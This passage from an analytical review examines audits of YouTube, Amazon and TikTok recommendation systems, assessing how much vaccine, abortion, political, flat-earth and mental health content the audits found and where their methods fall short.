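The difference between the 2019 and 2021 results does not establish that YouTube had weakened its protections, because the 2021 accounts had watched 40 promoting videos before this measurement, while the 2019 accounts had watched at most 20. The pandemic had also changed what people posted about vaccines. Even trivial events affected the results, as when Lana Del Rey released a song with "Chemtrails" in its title and it appeared in the results for that topic. The comparison therefore neither confirms nor refutes YouTube's claims about its 2019 changes.

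### People who went looking for anti-vaccine videos

Between December 2021 and August 2022, Ng and colleagues instead had 113 people start from a reliable source, a 38-second World Health Organization (WHO) video about the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines. They tried to reach an anti-vaccine video in as few clicks as possible, using only YouTube's recommendations. Thirty-three participants were public health professionals and other volunteers connected with the WHO or the United Nations, and 80 were paid workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. All of them used YouTube with their own viewing histories.

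Of the 33 volunteers, 29 failed to find an anti-vaccine video within five steps, as did 64 of the 80 paid workers. Such videos averaged well below 6% of recommendations at every step. For the WHO and United Nations group, pro-vaccine videos rose from 22.5% of recommendations at the first step to about 40% later.

This is fairly strong evidence that recommendations don't lead people from reliable vaccine information to misinformation, since these participants were trying to get there. It is weaker evidence about how much misinformation the recommendations contained. If 2% of recommendations were anti-vaccine and they were spread evenly, five pages of 20 recommendations would contain at least one 87% of the time. Either the true share was lower, or a few people received most of these videos, or participants couldn't recognise them from their titles. Many participants were unsure whether the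 videos they had watched were anti-vaccine.

The classifier could also have mislabeled some videos as anti-vaccine. It was correct on 72% of a test set of only 37 videos. Its "anti-vaccine or hesitancy" category included opposition to vaccine mandates, which need not involve a false claim.

For comparison, the researchers ran two automated versions 40 times each, for ten steps, starting from the same WHO video. One used YouTube's data service and the other used a clean browser with no cookies. By the end, about 90% of the recommendations were unrelated to vaccines, and many were popular videos on other health topics, such as seizures or vitamin D.

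Ng and colleagues conclude that automated tests without a viewing history are a poor substitute for real users. That may be right, but the real users also clicked on whichever video seemed most likely to oppose vaccines, while the software followed the top recommendation. This difference alone could have kept the users' recommendations on the subject of vaccines. Only a comparison at the first step, when the users and the software had the same page open, can separate the effect of viewing history from the effect of later choices.

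### Abortion videos and six viewing histories

Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024), in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, controlled the choices more tightly and varied the watch history. They created six YouTube accounts and gave each of four a history of 70 to 130 videos on feminism, anti-feminism, medicine or conspiracy theories such as flat earth. The other two had no history.

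Every account then searched for abortion. Three used only that word, while the medical account, the conspiracy account and one of the empty accounts used phrases likely to bring up misinformation, such as "abortion causes cancer" and "abortion herbs are safer". After that, the accounts watched only recommended videos with "abortion" in the title, for about ten seconds each.

The three accounts that had used loaded searches rarely received misleading recommendations, and the researchers put the misleading share at 4%. Many of the most prominent videos debunked false claims. The conspiracy account did no worse than the empty one. The medical account received the fewest debunking videos, which would matter if it held for more than one account.

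These reassuring figures cover a small part of what YouTube recommended. The accounts encountered 11,174 different videos, but one person labelled only the top 1% from each account, ranked by how widely and prominently YouTube recommended them. For the medical account, that is about 58 of 5,761 videos. A false video that YouTube recommended once or twice would almost never have been labelled, so the audit is good evidence only about the abortion videos that YouTube promoted most.

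It also provides little evidence about the effect of viewing history. Lahsaini and colleagues acknowledge that the original history may have lost its influence, because each account later watched far more abortion videos than it had watched on its original theme.

### Amazon's shelves of anti-vaccine books

Amazon makes its money from sales, so clicks and purchases matter more there than watch time. Its pages carry lists such as "Customers who bought this item also bought", which recommend products based on past purchases. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (Juneja and Mitra, 2021) tested whether these lists favour false health claims.

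In May 2020, researchers used software to run 48 vaccine-related searches on Amazon each day for 15 days, without logging in. Of the results, 10.47% promoted health misinformation and 8.99% debunked it. Of the recommendations on the pages of the top three results, 12.95% promoted misinformation and about 2% debunked it. Most of the misleading items were books, but some were supplements or anti-vaccine T-shirts.

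To measure how high such items ranked, the researchers scored each result 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 otherwise. They then averaged the scores down to each position in the list, and averaged those averages:

B(r) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sᵣ)/r

bias = [B(1) + B(2) + … + B(n)]/n

Here sᵣ is the score of the result in position r, and n is the number of results. Three results scored 1, 0 and −1, in that order, have running averages of 1, 0.5 and 0, which give a bias of 0.5. In reverse order, their bias is −0.5. The search "vaccine", which gives no sign that the user opposes vaccines, reached a bias of 0.99 in at least one of Amazon's sort orders, so almost every result near the top promoted misinformation.

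The sort order made a large difference. Sorting by average customer review gave the highest bias towards misinformation, presumably because people who buy anti-vaccine books tend to like them. Replacing clicks with customer ratings would therefore not have helped here, even though a good review is a clearer sign of approval than a click. "Newest arrivals" was the only order that leaned towards debunking, but newer books may have been more accurate, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of sorting by date.

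In August 2020, Juneja and Mitra built up a week of history on 36 new accounts. Each account repeated one action every day, such as clicking on a book, adding it to the cart or following its author. Each account did this with only one type of book: misleading, neutral or debunking. Clicking on a book affected the homepage, but searching for a book or following an author did not.

For accounts that clicked on misleading books, misinformation on the homepage rose gradually until, on the fourth day, every recommendation the researchers checked promoted it. Accounts that clicked on neutral books saw none all week. This comparison makes the result convincing because all the accounts ran on the same days. The increase also fits the definition of drift, although the accounts' daily clicks were in effect requests for more. However, the researchers used only two accounts for each combination and checked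 only the first two products in each homepage list.

Adding a misleading book to the cart led to less misinformation on the homepage than just clicking on the book. Juneja and Mitra infer that Amazon recommends products more aggressively when a customer is interested but hasn't yet shown an intention to buy. But adding a book to the cart also brings up an extra homepage list, "Inspired by your shopping trends", which may have lowered the average simply by containing less misinformation.

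The result most relevant to unrequested content is that, in the May data, the pages of debunking books recommended more misinformation than the pages of neutral products did. In August, the page for *Reasons to Vaccinate: Proof That Vaccines Save Lives* recommended several misleading products. A customer reading about that book had shown an interest in vaccines, but hardly in arguments against them. Amazon's system seems to have treated debunking and misleading books as similar because the same people looked at both. Clicks and purchases explain only part of the problem, because another 98 misleading products appeared as sponsored recommendations, which sellers pay for.

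### How YouTube's medical rules changed

YouTube cannot recommend a video it has removed, so the audits of YouTube partly reflect its removal rules. YouTube banned false claims about COVID-19 vaccines in October 2020 and extended the ban to other approved vaccines in September 2021. The wider ban covered content that "falsely alleges that approved vaccines are dangerous and cause chronic health effects", as quoted by Ng and colleagues. In July 2022, according to Lahsaini and colleagues, YouTube announced that it would also remove false claims about abortion and instructions for dangerous methods.

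A year after their audit, Srba and colleagues checked how many of the videos had disappeared. Of 449 videos that promoted misinformation, 64 (about 14%) were gone, compared with about 1% of debunking videos and 2% of neutral ones. Nearly half of the 64 were about vaccines. YouTube was removing misinformation, especially about vaccines, faster than other content, but most of the videos promoting misinformation were still available.

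YouTube later relaxed its rules. In September 2025, lawyers for its parent company, Alphabet, told the House Judiciary Committee that YouTube had retired its last separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024. They also said YouTube would offer a way to return to creators whose channels it had closed for breaking COVID-19 rules that no longer applied.

These changes have made some of the findings out of date. Tang and colleagues collected their data before any of the pandemic rules, and Srba and colleagues collected theirs before the ban covered vaccines in general, so neither study gives a current rate for vaccine misinformation. The reassuring result from Ng and colleagues may no longer hold, because YouTube has since withdrawn its special rules on COVID-19 vaccines, the subject they studied. They suggest that YouTube's removals may explain why their participants found so little misinformation.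 The abortion audit can't show what the 2022 rule achieved, even at the time, because nobody had run the same test before the rule was announced.

How quickly recommendations followed a change in viewing depends less on these rules. A ban on particular claims wouldn't by itself alter that speed, though it could have changed too, since YouTube keeps revising its recommender.

### Accounts with no interest in health

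No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much health misinformation reaches accounts that start with no sign of interest in health. Li and colleagues' experiment used clean viewing histories but didn't count health misinformation.

Recent health audits still tend to begin with a user request. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast cancer misinformation on TikTok, tests the search function, not the feed. *AutoLike* (2025) notes that earlier audits often involve searching for and watching particular content before examining the feed. Its software learns which actions most efficiently steer a feed towards a chosen subject, rather than testing what the feed recommends without such steering.

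The nearest match to this question is a preliminary study by Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations*. The researchers had test browsers play one sports video on YouTube, because its homepage shows no recommendations until a visitor has watched something. The browsers then opened articles on other websites that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had tagged as misinformation, and returned to YouTube. Nothing the browsers had done on YouTube indicated an interest in the articles' subjects, but Google could detect the visits to the articles through its trackers on other websites.

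The researchers scored how closely the text of each recommended video resembled a set of known false claims, on a scale from −1 to 1. After the reading, the average score rose by 0.0134 in Chrome, which allowed the tracking, but did not rise in Brave, a browser that blocks it. This difference suggests that reading outside YouTube can influence its recommendations.

The score doesn't show whether the recommendations became less accurate, because a video that debunks a false claim uses much the same words as one that promotes it, and both would raise the score. The false claims also covered every subject that PolitiFact checks, not just health. The design includes a group of browsers that watch the sports video and read no articles. Counting the false health videos on their homepages over several weeks would come close to the missing test, but the preliminary results don't include such a count.

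## TikTok over sixteen days: vaccines, climate, flat earth and politics

Pecher and colleagues began by requesting the subject, as most of the health audits of YouTube and Amazon did, but they then followed TikTok feeds for up to 15 days, which gave drift more time to appear. They ran 68 test accounts through American internet addresses, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026. The subjects were vaccines, climate change, US politics and the belief that the earth is flat. For each subject, half of the 64 accounts took one side and half took the other.

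The first day was for seeding, which gives a test account an interest before measurement starts. Software searched TikTok for phrases such as "covid vaccine doesn't work" or "how vaccines work explained". It then picked 25 videos that matched the account's side, watched them in full, and liked and bookmarked them. After a day's pause, the account scrolled through its For You feed, TikTok's main screen, for about an hour a day.

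The software used a language model, GPT-4.1, to decide how to treat each video in the feed, based on the description, the on-screen text and a transcript of the sound. If the video matched the account's subject and side, the software watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. It skipped most other videos after one or two seconds.

Cooking was the neutral comparison, and the 64 accounts engaged with every cooking video in their feeds as positively as with videos on their own subject. Half had also watched 25 cooking videos during seeding, while the rest had started with only the polarising subject. The last four accounts, which had no assigned interest in cooking, started with both sides of US politics and ran for nine days.

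### Three measures of drift

Pecher and colleagues divided the feeds into half-hour blocks and followed three quantities from block to block. In each block, P is the number of videos on the polarising subject, C the number on cooking and U the number on anything else. S and O are the polarising videos that support and oppose the position in question. The paper's descriptions amount to these formulas:

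preference-aligned share = (P + C)/(P + C + U)

topic score = (P − C)/(P + C)

stance score = (S − O)/(S + O)

Suppose a block contains 6 flat-earth videos, 18 cooking videos and 16 others. The preference-aligned share is 24/40, or 60%, and the topic score is (6 − 18)/24 = −0.5. If 5 of the flat-earth videos promote the belief and 1 debunks it, the stance score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

A positive stance score means misinformation for flat earth but accurate information for vaccines, because "support" there means support for vaccination. For politics, it means right-leaning content. The scores don't measure how many videos about a topic a block contains. A block whose only vaccine video is anti-vaccine has a stance score of −1, the same as a block with forty vaccine videos that are all anti-vaccine.

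### What happened to each subject

In the accounts that had started with both interests, videos on those two subjects soon made up about 70% of the feed, and nearly all of those videos were about cooking. After three days the researchers had these accounts watch another 25 videos on the polarising subject, which made little difference.

The accounts that had started with only a polarising subject are more informative. There were eight for each subject.

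| Subject | Videos on the subject in 15 days | Average per account | Course of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Under 1 | Mostly unrelated videos at first, then cooking |
| Vaccines | 126 | 16 | A few at the start; cooking passed half of the feed only near the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | 92 | Rose at first; cooking dominated after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | 640 | Roughly 60 to 80% of the feed after the first day, with cooking steady at about 25% |

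The share of political videos in the feed stayed steady except for two dips, late on the third and sixth days, when it fell to about 20% before recovering. Pecher and colleagues interpret these dips as exploration by the recommender. Auditors who stopped on the third evening might have concluded that TikTok was steering the accounts away from politics.

An appendix to the paper gives lower totals of 3, 121, 472 and 3,010 without explaining the difference, though the subjects rank in the same order. The appendix also counts the other videos in the feeds. Of the 10,003 videos it lists for the vaccine accounts, 94% were about neither vaccines nor cooking. Vaccine videos never made up much of these feeds, so it is a stretch to say that cooking displaced them. That description fits flat earth better, because flat earth videos were becoming more common until cooking overtook them.

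TikTok accounts that had searched for and liked anti-vaccine videos saw an average of about two videos for or against vaccines in 15 days. By contrast, watching anti-vaccine videos on YouTube in 2021 led to more of them.

Accounts that had started with pro-vaccine videos saw more vaccine videos, including 14 against vaccination that they had not asked for. It is unclear whether 14 is the total for the four accounts or the average for each. Each account saw roughly 1,250 videos, so the share would be about 0.3% if 14 is the total and 1.1% if it is the average. If it is the total, labelling errors could explain most of it, because GPT-4.1 got the side wrong in 10% of the vaccine videos the researchers tested it on, and the four accounts saw roughly 118 vaccine videos between them.

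The flat-earth results were different. Accounts that had started with content promoting flat-earth belief saw far more videos on the subject than accounts that had started with debunking videos, which saw about eight on average. Most of the flat-earth videos the first group received promoted the belief, so TikTok did supply misinformation for several days to accounts that had requested it.

### Suppression, scarcity or the accounts' own likes

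Pecher and colleagues call the decline of the three misinformation-prone subjects a "neutralising effect" and see signs that TikTok suppresses these subjects. They found some independent support for this while preparing their searches, when TikTok sometimes returned only a notice that the topic was unavailable. This was common for climate change. If TikTok restricts a subject in search, it may well restrict it in the feed too.

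If TikTok was suppressing videos, it may have been cautious about whole subjects rather than just false claims. Half of the climate accounts had asked for videos that accept climate science, and they also got almost none. Videos promoting flat-earth belief, which is plainly false, did better than videos rebutting it. TikTok perhaps saw flat earth as too harmless to restrict.

TikTok may have recommended some subjects less often because fewer videos about them were available. Pecher and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding up the popularity of ten common hashtags for each subject. The totals were 177.6 million for cooking, 31.1 million for US politics, 22.3 million for vaccines, 1.2 million for climate change and 0.6 million for flat earth. Popularity alone predicts the feeds poorly. Politics had 1.4 times the hashtag total of vaccines but about 40 times as many recommended videos,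 and flat earth had nearly six times as many videos as vaccines despite having a small fraction of the hashtag total.

These totals are a weak measure of supply, though. A hashtag's total builds up over years, and many vaccine videos presumably date from the pandemic, but a feed needs videos recent enough to recommend today. The paper acknowledges that the larger supply of cooking videos may explain part of the result. A better test would seed some accounts with a harmless subject as rare as flat earth, such as lacemaking. If lacemaking also disappeared within a week, low supply could explain the result without assuming that TikTok was protecting users from harmful content.

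The researchers' rule for liking videos also favored cooking. Kaplan and colleagues found that cooking is common on TikTok even for accounts that skip everything. Suppose that an account interested in vaccines sees eight cooking videos and one vaccine video in an evening. It likes all eight cooking videos, but it likes the vaccine video only if that video takes the account's side. The recommender then has eight likes for cooking and at most one for vaccines when it selects the next day's videos. This is the feedback loop from the earlier toy example, except that here the test design gave cooking the advantage.

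Two harmless interests can crowd each other in the same way. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025), food eventually made up a little over half of the feed for accounts interested only in food. For accounts interested in both food and gaming, the feed settled at about 18% food and 49% gaming. Food lost roughly two-thirds of its share to gaming, though TikTok has no evident reason to suppress recipes. Still, food kept 18%, while vaccine and climate videos almost vanished when they competed with cooking. Either scarcity or suppression seems to have added to the effect of ordinary competition, but the design doesn't show which.

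Pecher and colleagues also cite an audit of YouTube Shorts that began with the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election, and found that recommendations moved rapidly towards entertainment. A general pull towards popular, light material would produce the same result on TikTok without any policy on misinformation. That pull may not protect people equally on every subject, and the audit didn't cover mental health, where people who search are often looking for help.

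### How closely a feed follows past behaviour

TikTok usually adapts quickly to a user's interests, which makes the near-absence of vaccine videos more striking. Baumann and colleagues used software to run 42 accounts between June and August 2024, each for about a week and 3,000 videos. When a video matched an account's interest, the software liked it, replayed it one to three times and followed its creator. It skipped other videos after playing 5 to 10% of their length.

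Matching videos suddenly became more frequent after an average of 66 videos for the gaming accounts and 140 for the food accounts. The researchers estimate that 200 videos take about an hour and a half to watch. Over the whole run, 67% of videos matched for the gaming accounts and 52% for the food accounts. For comparison, food made up only about 3% of the feed in several gaming accounts.

Personalisation on TikTok seems to rise quickly and then level off, at least for popular subjects and enthusiastic accounts. Even in the strongest cases, about a third of the feed stayed outside the account's interests. Baumann and colleagues had hoped to include accounts with no interests, which would have shown what TikTok offers unprompted, but TikTok removed them during the experiment. They chose gaming and food because videos about both are plentiful, so their results don't show that personalisation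 would rise as fast for a rarer subject.

Real people send much weaker and more mixed signals. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used viewing records that 347 people had obtained from TikTok under European data protection law and donated to researchers. They analysed the first 1,000 recorded videos of each of the 220 people who had enough data. They counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag or a creator with one of the previous 50 videos that the person had liked or watched to the end.

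Some matches happen by chance, because unrelated videos often share a hashtag. To measure this, the researchers shuffled videos between people, and 20% still counted as personalised. In the real feeds, the figure was slightly over 50%. Allowing for chance, they conclude that past behaviour explains 30% to 50% of recommendations. The level of personalisation changed little after the first 100 videos, so these feeds did not become steadily more personalised, at least within 1,000 videos.

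That leaves 50 to 70% of a typical feed unexplained. Any unrequested harmful videos would fall in this share, but it's an upper limit on what was unrequested, because the method accounts for only hashtags, creators and a few recorded actions. If TikTok recommends a video because people with similar tastes enjoyed it, the method counts it as exploration. The study also didn't label harm, and most of the unexplained videos were probably dances, jokes and pets.

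Vombatkere and colleagues report that liking and following personalise a feed the most. The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the least personalised quarter. This result is partly circular, because the method uses likes and follows to decide whether a video counts as personalised. When someone likes more videos, the method has more chances to find a match, even if TikTok ignores the likes.

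### Political feeds that leaned right, and one that leaned left

Of these subjects, TikTok sustained politics most readily, and audits disagree about which side gains. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 323 runs of test accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia between April and November 2024. Each partisan account spent one day watching up to 400 videos favouring one party, then six days watching its feed. Other accounts skipped the first day's partisan videos.

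Republican accounts received about 11.8% more videos from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. Videos attacking Democrats were the most likely to be shown to accounts on the opposing side. The accounts had clearly asked for political videos, but not for ones favouring the other party.

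The amount of political content jumped after seeding and then declined through the week, but stayed above the level of the unseeded accounts. This fits reasonably well with the steady political feeds in the 2025 audit, because Pecher and colleagues' accounts kept rewarding political videos, while these accounts watched whatever TikTok showed them. Ibrahim and colleagues also report that feeds became more partisan "over time", but they created new accounts every week. Their trend therefore shows how TikTok's recommendations to new accounts changed as the election approached, rather than drift within any one feed.

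The researchers tested whether engagement could explain the tilt by drawing random samples of the videos, giving more weight to those with more likes, comments, views or followers. None of the 48 versions of this test produced a gap as large as the real one. Republican videos did better on comments, likes, plays and shares, but the best combination of these measures explained only 5.7% of the gap. Nature later published the paper as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026). Co-author Yasir Zaki told PsyPost that the tilt could not come from "differences in how people engage with the content".

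The test does not fully support that claim, because it measured engagement only through public counts. TikTok also records how long each person watches, which outsiders can't see. If Democrats watched attacks on their own party to the end, perhaps in irritation, a feed that rewards watch time would show them more. Facebook's formula did something similar with angry reactions. The paper lists hidden engagement data among its limitations, and an engagement objective remains a possible cause.

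A year later, the tilt had disappeared or reversed. Among Pecher and colleagues' one-sided political accounts, left and right received similar numbers of matching videos, with no significant difference. The four accounts that had started with both sides leaned left from the beginning. Their stance score moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days, meaning right-leaning videos fell from 15% to 10% of the partisan total. This drift is much smaller than the initial imbalance, and four accounts over nine days is a small sample.

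TikTok's feed may show more criticism of whoever is in power because people make and watch more of it. That would fit both audits. In 2024, when the Democrats held the White House, attacks on Democrats spread furthest, and in January 2026, when Donald Trump held it, left-leaning videos dominated. Neither study tested this explanation.

An audit by Donghee Shin and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich (2024) had a more worrying result. According to Pecher and colleagues, it found that TikTok moved accounts towards far-right content they had not sought, which would be drift in the full sense. The 2025 audit can't confirm or refute this. It put all right-leaning videos into one category, so a feed could go from tax cuts to white nationalism without changing its stance score.

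Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for misinformation by comparing transcripts with 20,950 false headlines collected by fact-checkers. Fewer than 1% of videos on any side closely matched a headline. This is mildly reassuring, but a video can spread a false claim in words very different from the headline's, and only about a quarter of the recommended videos had a transcript.

### Earlier audits that did not repeat

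These political results could differ because TikTok changed, the news changed or the methods differed. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty when they tried to repeat a study by Vombatkere and colleagues and a 2022 audit by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman of which actions personalise a feed. Their attempt took five months and about nine person-months.

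Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of accounts in January and February 2025. Both accounts in a pair scrolled through up to 1,000 videos over four sessions, and one did something extra, such as liking certain videos or watching them for longer. Several of the earlier findings failed to hold:

| Question | Earlier finding | Finding in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which action matters most? | Following a creator | Watching for longer |
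| Does watching beyond 75% of a video add much? | No | Yes, if the account replays it several times |
| How similar are the feeds of two accounts that behave identically? | About 35% | About 10% |

The one finding that did hold up was that about 36% of videos matched the accounts' interests, which is within the 30 to 50% that Vombatkere and colleagues had estimated for real users.

Some obstacles came from the original studies. One study's code was incomplete, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video. In some of the earlier tests, accounts had even watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of the other videos. The 2022 audit had also given its accounts an interest in a sports event held that year, which hardly anyone was still posting about in 2025.

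TikTok caused other problems. Advertisements had grown to about one item in four, the website's layout changed during the study, and TikTok banned five accounts before those accounts had finished and 15 more afterwards. In Italy the bans came so fast that the researchers gave up. Bans also forced Ibrahim and colleagues to stop in November 2024, so nobody can extend their series to cover the period after the election.

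The results also depended on how similarity was measured, so a platform and its critics could cite the same data to support different claims. Accounts in different countries seemed to have almost nothing in common under a strict comparison of hashtags, but their feeds were around 65% similar under a looser one.

For these reasons, the results of a single TikTok audit can go out of date quickly, though some should last longer than others. Several teams, using different methods in different years, have found that TikTok responds to what an account watches but leaves a substantial part of the feed for other things. Findings about which party gains, or how many vaccine videos an account receives, depend much more on the month. Another reason for caution is that identical accounts received feeds with low similarity, and Pecher and colleagues had only four accounts for each side of each subject.

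Mosnar and colleagues also asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, which few audits do. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected. TikTok may therefore have ignored some of the likes and follows in the experiment, which could explain why watching seemed to matter most.

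The September 2025 vaccine accounts also used the website. If TikTok ignored their likes and bookmarks, it had only their searches and 25 completed videos to suggest an interest in vaccines. Someone who likes anti-vaccine videos in the phone app might see many more than two in 15 days.

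## TikTok and mental health content after a single search

The vaccine accounts in the sixteen-day audit liked every video that matched their side but still saw very few. Jamie and colleagues got a much stronger response from TikTok with much weaker signals of interest in mental health. Their 30 accounts searched for the subject only on the first day and never liked or followed anything, yet mental health videos soon took up almost half the feed of the accounts that lingered on them.

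### One day of searching and three ways of watching

The audit ran from 1 to 7 January 2026 through American internet addresses. Half the accounts began with two searches that expressed loneliness or low mood, and the other half with two that asked for help or advice. After each search, the software played seven of the results for 10 to 15 seconds each. It then scrolled through 40 videos in the For You feed that day and on each of the next six days, without searching again.

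From then on, the accounts differed only in how long they stayed on each video. Five accounts tried each combination of search and behaviour.

| Behaviour | Time on mental health videos | Time on other videos |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | About 32 seconds | About 7 seconds |
| Avoidant | About 7 seconds | About 32 seconds |
| Passive | 6 to 8 seconds | 6 to 8 seconds |

The language model GPT-4o-mini labelled the videos in two stages. While a video played, it used a screenshot, including any caption and on-screen text, to classify the video as related to mental health or not. That label determined how long the engaged and avoidant accounts watched. The model was instructed to include doubtful cases, and a person crying on screen counted as a sign of relevance. After the audit, it used the saved text to label videos as potentially supportive or potentially harmful, and sorted the potentially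 harmful ones into types, such as misinformation or suicide and self-harm. Neither stage used the sound, so both could have missed harmful messages that were only spoken.

### What the accounts received

The software collected 8,727 videos, about 420 of which seem to be results from the first day's searches. The averages below cover the whole week and include those results.

| Behaviour | First-day search | Mental health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
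|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% |
| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% |
| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% |

Watch time affected the amount of mental health content far more than the search did. In the engaged accounts, the share rose for several days and then levelled off, whichever search they had made. In the passive and avoidant accounts, it fell sharply on the second day and then stayed roughly level.

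The search mainly changed the mix of supportive and harmful videos. Engaged accounts that had searched for help received more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress received more harmful ones. Jamie and colleagues conclude that the wording of the search "does not meaningfully shape safety outcomes". That seems too strong, because among engaged accounts the share of harmful videos was about a third lower after a search for help than after one expressing distress.

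Some of that difference may come from the search results, which made up 14 of each account's 294 videos, or 4.8%. If every result from the distress searches was harmful and none from the help searches was, the results could explain the whole gap between the two avoidant groups and most of the gap between the passive ones. They could explain only about half of the 9.4-point gap between the engaged groups, so the search probably influenced what TikTok recommended to accounts that kept watching.

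The paper's appendix also gives a much higher rate of harmful videos for the feed alone, 42.4% for engaged accounts. The two sets of figures can't both be right, since feed videos made up about 95% of the total. The lower set is more plausible, because the higher one would leave almost no room for the supportive videos that outnumbered harmful ones after a search for help.

Even the lower figures are odd, because they imply that a larger share of mental health videos were potentially harmful in passive and avoidant feeds (80 to 94%) than in engaged feeds (39 to 60%). Perhaps avoidance removed harmless videos more thoroughly than harmful ones. But labelling errors could produce the same pattern, for instance if the model misclassified a cheerful motivational clip as a mental health video and then labelled it "toxic positivity".

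### How much the labelling errors could explain

The model's F1 score of 64.52% for potentially harmful content came from only 100 videos that a person had also labelled. The formula is:

F1 = 2C/(2C + W + M)

Here C is the number of harmful videos the model correctly flagged, W is the number of other videos it wrongly flagged, and M is the number of harmful videos it missed. In a sample of 100, the reported score fits 10 correct flags and 11 errors (W + M), since 20/(20 + 11) = 0.645.

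The F1 score doesn't show whether the model missed harmful videos or wrongly flagged others. If all 11 errors were missed videos, there were about twice as many harmful videos as the model flagged. If all 11 were false alarms, the model wrongly flagged 12% of the videos that weren't harmful, a rate that could account for every harmful video the avoidant accounts appeared to receive.

According to the appendix, the model that identified mental health videos in the first stage of labelling found all the relevant videos in the sample, but only 63% of those it flagged were relevant. This is consistent with 12 correct flags out of 19, which would mean it wrongly flagged 7 of the 88 unrelated videos, or 8%. Correcting for that rate would lower the mental health share to about 41% for engaged accounts, 11% for passive ones and 4% for avoidant ones. Because the sample is so small, the true error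 rate could be as low as 4% or as high as 15%. At the upper end, the avoidant accounts might have received no mental health videos after the first day.

The evidence therefore establishes the difference between engaged and avoidant accounts, but not that harmful content never fell to zero. In at least 98.5% of daily sessions, the model labelled at least one of the first 40 videos potentially harmful. But if it wrongly flagged just 5% of harmless videos, about 87% of sessions with 40 harmless videos would still contain a false alarm (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

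Toxic positivity and self-diagnosis were the most common types of harmful content. Videos labelled as suicide or self-harm were somewhat less common but appeared under all three behaviours. The suicide and self-harm labels matter most, but the sample was too small to measure their accuracy separately. A person could have checked every video in that category by hand, which would have made the most serious finding much stronger.

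### The account that never searched

Every account in the audit searched for mental health content, so there is no baseline for a new account that makes no searches. Jamie and colleagues infer from the later recommendations that a single search leaves "a lasting footprint". But 15% might be TikTok's normal level for such a broad category, especially in the first week of January, when self-improvement videos may be unusually common. Five passive accounts that had searched for cooking instead would have helped settle this. The accounts also watched 14 search results, so any footprint could come from watching those videos as much as from the search.

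The passive accounts come closest to testing for drift, because they gave every video about the same attention. Their exposure did not grow between the second day and the seventh. The earlier fall is harder to interpret. A related measure, the share of "sensitive" videos, was 31 to 36% on the first day and 15 to 19% in later passive feeds. If the first-day figure includes the 14 search results, they could account for 26 percentage points of it. Without them, the feed would have started at about 7 to 14%, and the passive accounts would have seen a small rise after the search instead of a fall. That rise would be a delayed response to the search request rather than drift.

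*AutoLike* includes the kind of control that this audit lacks, an account that scrolled through 200 videos on a reset feed and gave no sign of interest in anything. In its full design, the steering program learns by trial and error and can aim for a mood as well as a subject. Each video gets a score from 0 to 1 for the subject, x, and another for sadness, y. If the goal is sad videos on the subject, the reward for an action depends on how close the next video comes to scoring 1 on both:

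reward = 1 − √[(1 − x)² + (1 − y)²]/√2

A cheerful video entirely on the subject scores 1 on one measure and 0 on the other, which gives a reward of about 0.29. A video that scores 0.5 on both gets a reward of 0.5, so the program would favour a partial match on both measures over a perfect match on only one.

Training the program would have required thousands of videos for each subject, and TikTok sometimes stopped the accounts from watching more, so the researchers tested a fixed rule instead. The software liked videos that matched the target and skipped the rest. It stopped once it had seen at least 100 videos and had liked at least four of the last ten.

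After 125 videos, an account that liked only sad mental health videos had received about twice as many of them as the control. These videos concerned body image, bereavement, depression and self-harm. The control must have received some too, so a new feed can contain such videos without any request, but this doesn't show that they become more common over time.

An account that liked sad videos on any subject did not receive noticeably more of them than the control. Accounts that liked pet or sports videos received two to three times as many videos on their subject as the control. TikTok's system seems to respond more to what a video is about than to its mood, which might explain why searches for help and expressions of distress led to similar amounts of mental health content. But each test used only one account, and even identical TikTok accounts receive quite different feeds.

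### The feeds of people with eating disorders

Real people's feeds reflect months or years of such signals. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia, with those of 49 healthy people. The data covered one month and 1.03 million videos.

According to the abstract quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the feeds of people with eating disorders delivered 146% more appearance-focused videos, 335% more dieting videos and 142% more exercise videos. They also delivered 4,343% more (about 44 times as many) "toxic" videos, a category similar to content that promotes anorexia. Michigan State University (2026) reports this as "over 4,000 times more", which is roughly 90 times too high.

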